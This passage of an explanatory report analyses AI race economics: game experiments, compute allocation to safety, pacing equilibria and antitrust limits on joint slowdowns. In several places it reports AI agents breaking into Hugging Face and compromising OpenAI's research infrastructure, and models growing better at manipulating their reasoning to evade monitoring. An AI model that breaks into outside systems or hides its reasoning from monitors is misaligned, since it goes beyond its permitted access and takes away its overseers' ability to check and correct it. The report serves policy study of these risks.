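With a cap of 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each from a nine-round game, while two who always chose Safe would get 59 each. Even in that group, players often chose Unsafe.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful under a cap of 90 percent than under one of 60 percent, but they found no such difference (Cohen's d of −0.03, where 0.2 usually counts as a small effect). Players who took more risks in a separate gambling task weren't more likely to choose Unsafe either. The group with a cap of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. But at that cap, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so players had little reason to choose Safe.

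The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if a rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors, but earlier rounds influence both players, so the study can't establish the cause.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, though this result was significant only in some versions of the analysis. But after a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

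An idealised game like this can show that people follow a rival into risky behaviour when the rules reward speed, but not how often AI companies do so. AI executives have boards, engineers and years to think, and the players were risking small sums. Every player had one rival, so the experiment doesn't test whether more rivals make people less careful. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so it was more like a failed product than a catastrophe.

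In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) varied the number of players, but the players were AI models instead of people. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily as groups grew from three to five players, and the pattern differed between models. Some of the models recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the game, so their choices are weak evidence about competition.

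### Does safety work slow developers down?

All of the race models assume that safety reduces speed or strength. This is true of many safety measures, because engineers and chips assigned to testing can't train the next model at the same time, but it isn't true of all of them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader discussing the post *AI arms race* suggested that AI has to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, grew partly out of safety research and also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

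Suppose that in the toy race each unit of safety work also adds b units of speed. The chance of a safe outcome becomes N/[(1 − b)(2N − 1)], up to a maximum of 1. If b is a quarter, the chance is 89 percent with two firms, 80 percent with three and 74 percent with five. If b is a half, every firm puts everything into safety, however many firms there are. So the harm from competition depends heavily on how much speed safety work adds.

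However, developers can choose which safety work to do. A company under pressure will do the work that improves its product, such as training a model to follow instructions, and neglect the work that customers never notice. Checking whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, or protecting it from thieves, is mostly work of the second kind. The happy case therefore applies least to catastrophe and best to buyer harm, as with Tsoy's travel agencies, which also spent more on safety because accidents lost them business to rivals.

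The models also assume that being first is much more valuable than being second. So far, AI developers haven't kept their leads for long, as Anthropic's gains on OpenAI showed. If second place is nearly as good as first, developers have less reason to rush. When Gan halves the effect of a head start, the share of compute that the three laboratories in his model use for capability research falls from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

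But past leads may be a poor guide to future ones if the leader can use its best model to pull further ahead. Companies' beliefs also matter more than the facts, because a company that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will race just as hard as if it were right.

Finally, in the models of Polborn, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a disaster hurts every firm, whoever causes it, which gives the firms some reason for restraint. If every firm in the toy model suffers a loss as large as the prize when a disaster happens, the chance of a safe outcome is 80 percent with two firms, 75 percent with three and 71 percent with five. The shared loss makes firms more careful however many there are, but extra rivals still make a safe outcome less likely.

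The assumption is wrong for smaller accidents. If one developer's model leaks its customers' files, that developer loses business and its rivals gain some of it, so rivalry encourages care. The race models, which are about catastrophe, don't support the claim that competition makes ordinary products less safe.

A company would bear only a tiny part of the total loss from a catastrophe. *The Suicide Region* (2025) models the AI race as a series of investment decisions and concludes that the race will stop only if developers themselves bear the cost of a catastrophe. The paper calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Shavell's judgment-proof problem limits that remedy, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

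### One developer instead of several

If competition makes developers less careful, one remedy could be to allow only one developer. In the toy race, a single developer would put nearly everything into safety. Polborn also finds that a lone developer would choose a safer level than competitors do. In Gan's formula, a single laboratory faces the same hurdle as it would under a common rule, because it has no rival to outrun and bears all the hazard it creates.

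The effect of reducing the number of competitors is harder to judge when more than one remains. Going from three competitors to two raises the chance of a safe outcome from 60 to 67 percent in the toy race and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent in Gan's scenario. In Polborn's first example, however, it slightly raises the chance of catastrophe, from 6.1 to 6.7 percent. These models therefore give no firm reason to approve a merger between two of today's developers on safety grounds.

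A single developer would create dangers that the race models leave out. Its customers could not switch to a competitor, so they would lose their main protection against harm. It would have more money and fewer opponents when it lobbied for rules that suited it. Courts and regulators can now judge whether a developer took reasonable care partly by comparing it with other developers. With a monopolist they would lose that evidence, and the company's own practices would set the standard.

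A single dominant AGI would also leave only one chance to get its values right. *The Polarity Problem* offers a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all others, there is a 90 percent chance that it has the wrong values. With ten systems whose values are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one has the right values, but at least one almost certainly has the wrong ones. Having many systems is safer only if the good ones can restrain the bad ones. Systems trained by similar methods may also share the same faults, and ten of them would then be little better than one.

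A monopolist would also be careful only as long as it felt secure. If investors could fund a challenger, the monopolist would have to race against companies that did not exist yet. If all American developers merged, Chinese ones would still remain. Based on its model of an international race, RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development. The public project that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues propose avoids some of these dangers, because it adds a cautious developer and leaves the others in business. It would help only if it stayed cautious, which might be difficult for a government that thought it was losing the race.

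## How does access to computing power affect spending on safety?

In the race models, a developer divides one pool of resources between speed and safety, and much of that pool is compute. A developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, train a stronger model or do safety research. Safety research needs chips because researchers have to run a model many thousands of times to find its rare failures, and often use a second model to check the first.

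Suppose a developer rents a chip for $3 an hour and can earn $8 an hour by serving customers with it. Using the chip for safety research instead costs the developer $8 an hour in lost income. If the chip would otherwise sit idle, the research costs almost nothing extra. A shortage of compute therefore makes safety research more expensive even if the rent stays the same.

OpenAI has been short of compute all year. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in April that it wouldn't have enough even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). The company gave up its video generator, Sora, partly for this reason. Brockman also expects the developer with the most compute to win if rival models keep improving at a similar pace, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. A company that believes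 this will be reluctant to spare chips for work that doesn't help it compete.

### How much compute goes to safety

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received close to that amount. By the time of the report, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

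The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute that OpenAI already had. If the company's total compute tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 7 percent of the total a year later, about 2 percent after two years and under 1 percent after three.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources towards safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was putting more compute into understanding how its systems reason and act. Such statements are hard to compare with the 2023 promise unless OpenAI also gives its total compute and explains what it counts as safety.

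The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it won't pass this on to customers. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, so the added cost is much less than 20 percent of the company's total compute cost. If the system covered 40 percent of OpenAI's compute, for example, it would add 8 percent to the total. Monitoring also only catches bad behaviour in existing models, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to work out how to control future ones.

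Restricting a dangerous model doesn't automatically free compute for safety. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI limited Astra to more secure research environments. Researchers mostly found other models to train and experiment with. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the allocation of reinforcement learning chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total in use fell by only about 2 percent.

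### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

If compute is scarce, making it cheaper should let developers do more safety research. Cheaper compute also lets them build stronger models, which may be harder to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out which effect is larger.

In their model, each firm buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

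p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

- X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute that the firm spends on performance and safety.
- p is performance. A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of all the firms' performance.
- s is the odds that the firm doesn't cause a disaster. If s is 19, the odds are 19 to 1, or 95 percent.
- β and α are how quickly performance and safety improve with more compute.
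- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.
- A and B are how productive the firm is at each kind of work.

The winner gets a prize of 1 if no firm causes a disaster. If any firm does, all of them suffer a loss, d.

If a firm doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its performance rises by a factor of 2^β and its odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 0.5, the odds improve by 19 percent. With θ at 2, they worsen by 29 percent, even though the firm is doing twice as much safety work. Doubling compute improves safety only if θ is less than α/β.

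Firms also change how they divide their compute when its price changes, but Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies. For identical firms, cheaper compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is below α/β and less likely if θ is above it. They checked this by solving the model for many values, which is not a general proof.

The table applies their equations to two identical firms when the price of compute halves. α and β are both 0.5, and each firm would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning. The other values are invented so that the chance of disaster is 9.8 percent before the price falls.

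| θ | Chance of disaster after the price halves | Safety's share of compute before | Safety's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 23% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 26% | 24% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 43% | 50% |

In this example, the share of compute spent on safety is a poor measure of how likely disaster is. With θ at 0, the share falls, but disaster becomes less likely because the firms buy almost twice as much compute and do 62 percent more safety work. With θ at 2, disaster becomes more likely even though the share rises to a half. A developer that devotes a growing share of its compute to safety may just be building models that are harder to make safe.

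θ probably depends on the kind of harm. Jensen and colleagues point out that it may be low or even negative for products that customers won't buy if they're unsafe, such as self-driving cars. In that case, cheaper compute should reduce harm to buyers. Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models got larger.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI acknowledges that the most capable models can become harder to monitor. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at thinking without putting their thoughts into words, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This suggests a high θ for catastrophic dangers. But OpenAI hopes that AI systems will soon do safety research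 themselves, which would make extra compute more useful for safety and raise α. Nobody seems to have measured either number for catastrophic risks.

If θ is above the threshold, a chip maker that uses its market power to charge high prices makes a disaster less likely, even if it only wants profit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise found that extra resources can raise or lower the risk, though in their model the direction depends on the number of firms. Jensen and colleagues keep that number fixed, so they don't account for new developers that cheaper compute might attract.

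### Discounts for one developer and discounts for safety

Governments and cloud companies can also make compute cheaper for one developer and not its rivals. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm is free to be careful. But this creates a near-monopoly, and Jensen and colleagues assume that a firm gains nothing from better performance except a higher chance of winning. A modest discount, however, can make a disaster more likely.

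In the model, whether a discount on compute should go to the most careful developer depends on what makes it careful. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one firm thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, it is better to help that firm. If the firms instead differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to help the one that would lose less, because it would cut more corners to catch up if it fell behind. Discounted compute for a developer with a good reputation for safety could therefore backfire if it makes the others more desperate.

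A discount only for safety work has clearer benefits. Jensen and colleagues leave this for future research, but their equations can be used to calculate the effect of halving the price of safety compute alone. When θ is 2, the chance of disaster in the example falls from 9.8 to 8.7 percent, whereas the general discount raised it to 10.8. The firms still use some of the benefit to go faster, putting 18 percent more compute into performance. When θ is 0, both discounts reduce the risk to 7.8 percent, and the safety discount hardly speeds up the race.

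It is hard to check how a company uses the chips. A developer could claim the discount for safety work that also improves its product, then use the money it saves to build a stronger model. Giving computing power to researchers outside the competing companies partly avoids this problem.

### What suppliers and investors can demand

The need for compute has already changed how OpenAI is organised. It began in 2015 as a non-profit. Korinek and Vipra explain that it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for the growing cost of compute. OpenAI limited investors' profits, reportedly to 100 times the original investment for Microsoft's first $1 billion, and anything above the limit was to go to the non-profit. In October 2024, after raising another $6.6 billion, OpenAI committed to a new structure in which the non-profit would hold only a minority stake.

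OpenAI's original structure was meant to let the company put its mission ahead of profit, and the price of compute made the structure harder to maintain. This doesn't show that investors asked OpenAI to spend less on safety.

Chip suppliers also have bargaining power. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said "we need Nvidia, there's no question about it," even though OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño. A supplier with that much power could insist on safety tests before delivering more chips. It could also insist on larger orders or faster payment, which would increase its profits more.

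### Paying for chips before the revenue arrives

Developers often agree to pay for compute years before they know how much they will earn from it. This bill affects a company's decision to release a model if the company might run out of money. Otherwise it shouldn't, because the company owes the same amount either way.

Suppose a developer has $12 billion in cash, owes $3 billion a month for compute and earns $2 billion a month. A new model would bring in another $2 billion a month. The developer can afford to delay the model for six months of safety tests, because it would still have $6 billion left. If it started with only $3 billion, it would be bankrupt after three months. A company that could cancel some of its compute contracts would have more time. The owners of a company near bankruptcy also have less to lose from an accident, which is a form of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

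Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in* reported that early in 2026 OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. That was 46 times its 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, and it also burned through $8 billion that year. Revenue across the industry has since grown several-fold, so the gap is narrower now. OpenAI had cut the target from $1.4 trillion, which suggests that much of the planned spending wasn't binding. A share prospectus or loan agreement would be better evidence than a target, because it would have to list the payments the company cannot avoid.

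OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says financial pressure won't determine the company's safety decisions. In the Fortune interview *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that the company shouldn't train or release a model without a credible case that it is safe. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* quotes him as willing to tell investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest" but good for humanity. OpenAI paused some training in August and said the new safeguards had come at "great cost" (Fortune, 2026). The pause was a mild test of Altman's claim, though, because it lasted two weeks and work on products for customers continued throughout.

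Loyal customers may make a delay less damaging to a company's income. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argues in the Financial Times' *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (2026) that the company's real advantage is the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, so having the best model matters less. If she is right, OpenAI could fall behind for a few months without losing most of its income. The same article reports that senior staff were leaving as the company concentrated on ChatGPT, so serving a large customer base can also take resources away from research.

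### Researchers outside the companies

Customers can't see how thoroughly a developer has checked for the worst dangers, so they depend on someone else to check. Universities, non-profits and government institutes could do this, but they have far less compute than the companies they would be evaluating.

By August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers. Matching that over 250 working days would cost an outside researcher about $150,000 a year. Matching the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage would cost at least $1.75 million. OpenAI pays only its own computing costs. Large investigations cost even more. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

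Outsiders can't buy access to a model that isn't for sale, such as the internal research model mainly responsible for the break-in. They need the developer's permission to study it, and the developer can refuse, limit the number of tests or give them only a few days. An evaluator who hopes for access to the next model also has a reason to be tactful about the current one.

Anyone can study open-weight models without permission, but researchers still need chips to run them, and what they learn may not apply to the most capable closed models.

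### Compute as a point of oversight

The same concentration that gives suppliers power over developers could also help governments oversee developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats compute as a means of oversight. Governments can count chips more easily than ideas or lines of code, and only a few companies supply them. Brockman says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. A project of that size is hard to hide because it needs enormous buildings and well over 100 megawatts of electricity.

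Small computing clusters are a poor substitute for large ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 100,000 chips would pass that threshold in about three days, while 100 chips would take almost eight years.

Chip makers could record who buys their most powerful chips, and cloud companies could report any customer that rents enough of them for a very large training run. The government could then require the customer to test the model, protect it from theft or spend a minimum amount on safety. If the customer refused, the cloud company would have to stop renting chips to it. Because five companies own most of the world's AI compute, the rule would need to bind only a few suppliers.

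Inspectors can't tell what a company is doing with its chips just by counting them. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the total number of chips in the workloads it analysed hardly changed. An inspector who saw only that total couldn't have told whether the company was obeying its own restriction, let alone how much it was spending on safety. Developers also rent computing power from several cloud companies, so each supplier sees only part of their work. Inspectors would need records of individual projects, which developers will want to keep secret.

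Suppliers of computing power have a conflict of interest as safety inspectors. A cloud company earns more when its customers train larger models, so it has little reason to look for problems. SpaceX, for example, would risk losing its rent from Anthropic if it reported problems. Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so they could use safety reports to learn about a competitor's plans, or delay its work with unnecessary questions. An independent inspector could remove some of this conflict by receiving the information directly, but would still rely on the supplier for accurate records.

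Relying on a few suppliers also means that one failure can affect everyone. If a war or an earthquake stopped production at the chip manufacturer TSMC, developers would have to compete for existing chips, and safety research could easily lose out to paying customers. A similar problem exists within a single company. When OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, and reinforcement learning fell sharply. Using one central system let OpenAI stop the work quickly, but it also meant that one weakness put a great deal of work at risk.

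Concentrated compute can also lead many businesses to use the same few models, so that one flaw could make them all fail at once, a risk that worries insurers. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If they use unrelated models, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all use the same model and any serious failure affects all of them, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail together. The average number of failures is the same either way, but with a shared model there may be no unaffected hospital to take the patients.

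One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can repair it for everyone at once. Economies of scale also apply to safety research, so large developers can afford more of it, though they may spend the money on something else.

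## Can competing developers slow down without being forced to?

A developer that slows down alone risks losing the lead to a less careful rival. In Gan's model such restraint achieved little, but the laboratories couldn't respond to each other, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) identifies when two firms that care only about profit would hold back if each could change its speed at any time.

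### Racing, pacing and the safety threshold

Each of the two firms in the model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a steady speed g that neither firm can change. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Because the dangerous AI system already exists by then, the risk continues after a pause until the safety threshold catches up.

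A firm with capability A_i earns profits at a rate of e^(α · A_i − β · A_j), where A_j is its rival's capability. The parameter α is how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and the smaller parameter β is how quickly its rival's progress lowers them.

Suppose that α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, with time in years, and that safety advances at half of top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 40 minus 20, or 20 percent a year. If both pace, meaning that they advance exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If being above the threshold carries a constant hazard of 8 percent a year, the extra 10 percentage points of growth are worth more to the firms than the safety, so they race.

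With a hazard of 15 percent, both firms would be better off if both paced. But racing instead of pacing adds 20 points (half of 40) to a firm's own growth, whatever its rival does. That is still more than the 15-point hazard, so a firm gains by slowing down only if this leads its rival to slow down too.

For a constant hazard, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. They give three regions:

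- Low hazard (below 10 percent in the example): racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not.
- Middling hazard (10 to 20 percent): the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- High hazard (above 20 percent): pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not. Even if its rival always raced, a firm in the lead would gain by slowing to the speed of the threshold for a while.

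When the firms pace, the one that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits or moves with the threshold. Once they are level, both move with the threshold. In the middle region, the threat of a race can keep both firms to this arrangement, because each knows that if it breaks away, its rival will race too. In one example from this region, the paper's formulas imply that a firm with a small lead gains about 7 percent by slowing down if its rival stops racing after catching up, but loses about 1.5 percent if the rival keeps racing.

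In the low region, neither firm holds back, even at a hazard of 8 percent a year, which means a 55 percent chance of a disaster within ten years of racing. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about everyone else's losses. The hazard excludes accidents that hurt outsiders but leave both firms in business, like the Hugging Face break-in.

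Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. In the table, α and β stay the same and only g changes.

| Speed of safety work, as a share of top speed | Only racing if the yearly hazard is below | Only pacing if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 75% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% | 4% |

This effect has a limit if the danger is zero at the threshold and grows steadily as the firms move above it. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as fast as the firms do, because the firms barely get ahead of it.

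Patient firms also have more reason to slow down if the danger grows during a race. The worst risks then come late, so they matter more to a firm that cares about distant profits than to one about to run out of cash.

### When rivals can't see each other's progress

In the analysis so far, each firm knows exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, developers use new models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm can use this delay to race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival can't overcome.

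With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to six months if the hazard is 11 percent, 13 months if it is 12 percent and about three years if it is 15 percent. Above 20 percent, they can sustain it however long the delay, but racing also becomes an equilibrium again, under the weaker definition of equilibrium the paper uses for this case. So secrecy can remove the guarantee that firms will slow down when the danger is severe. Evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models would help by shortening the delay.

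The model also assumes only two firms, equally fast, with no newcomers. If OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, Google, xAI or a Chinese developer could overtake them, and each company would have to watch all the others. The model also assumes that the firms agree on where the safety threshold is, but real developers disagree. A developer that thinks it is still below the threshold will see no reason to wait for a rival that thinks both have crossed it.

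### What the 2026 proposals ask for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. As Fudenberg and Koh summarise it, the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

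1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, access like that of employees. They check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

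Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, he is claiming that the threshold would keep rising during the wait.

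On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, restrict the use of AI to build its own successors, and limit the pace of progress. Anthropic had already sent Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. But Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

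The most concrete proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, reported in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. During that time, a developer could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to build the next one. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the one before. A 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 180 days at most, and less in practice, because the developer could keep working with its older models.

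OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that even an AI that shares human values could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people. They want limits on that gap, which developers could relax as safety methods improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better.

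The table compares the two November essays, using Diario TI's accounts of both, including *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a limit | Capability passes a threshold without a matching improvement in safety | Capability passes a threshold before the developer has demonstrated adequate safeguards |
| Who sets the threshold | A qualified government agency | Developers, through a shared standard |
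| Who checks | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| What happens after a breach | Regulators can block training, release or internal use | Not specified |

A law like the one Amodei proposes would force the firms to choose differently. OpenAI's plan relies more on each developer expecting the others to cooperate, as in the middle region of the model. Altman and Brockman acknowledge part of the problem when they complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

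### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn price-fixing and most agreements to limit output without hearing a justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an output limit, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

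Even under the rule of reason, good intentions might not protect the companies. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But companies also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

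The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. If each developer decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. If they sign a contract to stop together, the risk is high. An intermediate option is for each developer to have its own contract with a shared auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

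In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves without a contract as long as they see and respond to each other's progress. Developers could therefore slow down lawfully, provided that each decides alone. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if others did the same is closer to an agreement.

European Union law is similar but has a more explicit exception. Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting production or technical development. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition in place. The European Commission once allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW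 €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A joint AI pause would hold back technology, as the carmakers' agreement did, but it would do so for a public benefit, which the Commission counted in favor of the washing-machine agreement.

### Safety standards and output limits

Competitors can lawfully cooperate on a good deal of safety work. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this policy as a model for AI but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that real safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley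 Woodward, who now leads the division, has invited developers to bring him their concerns.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a waiver so that companies could slow down together, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports. Koenig (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

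Two possible agreements show the difference. In the first, every developer promises to test whether new models can help make a pathogen, and to release only those that pass. A company with better safeguards can pass sooner and take customers from its rivals, so they still compete. In the second, every developer promises to release nothing before July. Better safeguards then earn a company nothing before July, and customers wait even for safe models. Amodei's capability thresholds are closer to the first agreement if a developer can get past them by improving its safeguards, and to the second if nobody knows how to satisfy them.

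A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed in July would exempt only exchanges of information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to NDTV Profit. The reported exemption doesn't cover training schedules or release dates, so it wouldn't protect a joint slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* repeats a mid-September Bloomberg report, based on a single unnamed source, that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill.

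New guidance from the authorities could also help, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into what it should contain. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that they promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants them to protect most collaborations between companies whose combined market share is under 20 percent, and joint research up to 25 percent. These limits would exclude the largest AI developers, whose cooperation matters most. OpenAI alone exceeds both limits in the consumer market.

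The simplest legal solution is for Congress to order the slowdown. Felstead points out that this would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

### The cartel objection

Critics think the largest developers want a slowdown for the same reasons companies usually want less competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said asking for regulation together with an antitrust exemption sounds like "moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accusing the developers of trying to "form a cartel".

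A slowdown could save the companies money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that it suits them because each new model costs more than the last, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Suppose two developers would each spend $10 billion on a new model that would mostly win customers from the other. If they agree to skip these models, they save $20 billion in total, but their customers lose improvements worth $30 billion. If the models would have been safe, the agreement is an ordinary cartel and leaves society $10 billion worse off. But if skipping them also lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point, the agreement prevents $50 billion in expected harm and leaves society $40 billion better off. The developers save $20 billion either way, so their enthusiasm doesn't show which kind of agreement it is.

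The best reply to the critics is that a slowdown can protect people who never bought anything, whereas a price-fixing agreement moves money from customers to sellers and protects nobody. Competition law is badly suited to weighing that benefit. The Mercatus Center, for instance, wants the authorities to ask whether a collaboration is likely to make consumers worse off, including by suppressing innovation. A pause looks bad on that test even if it prevents a great deal of harm to people outside the market.

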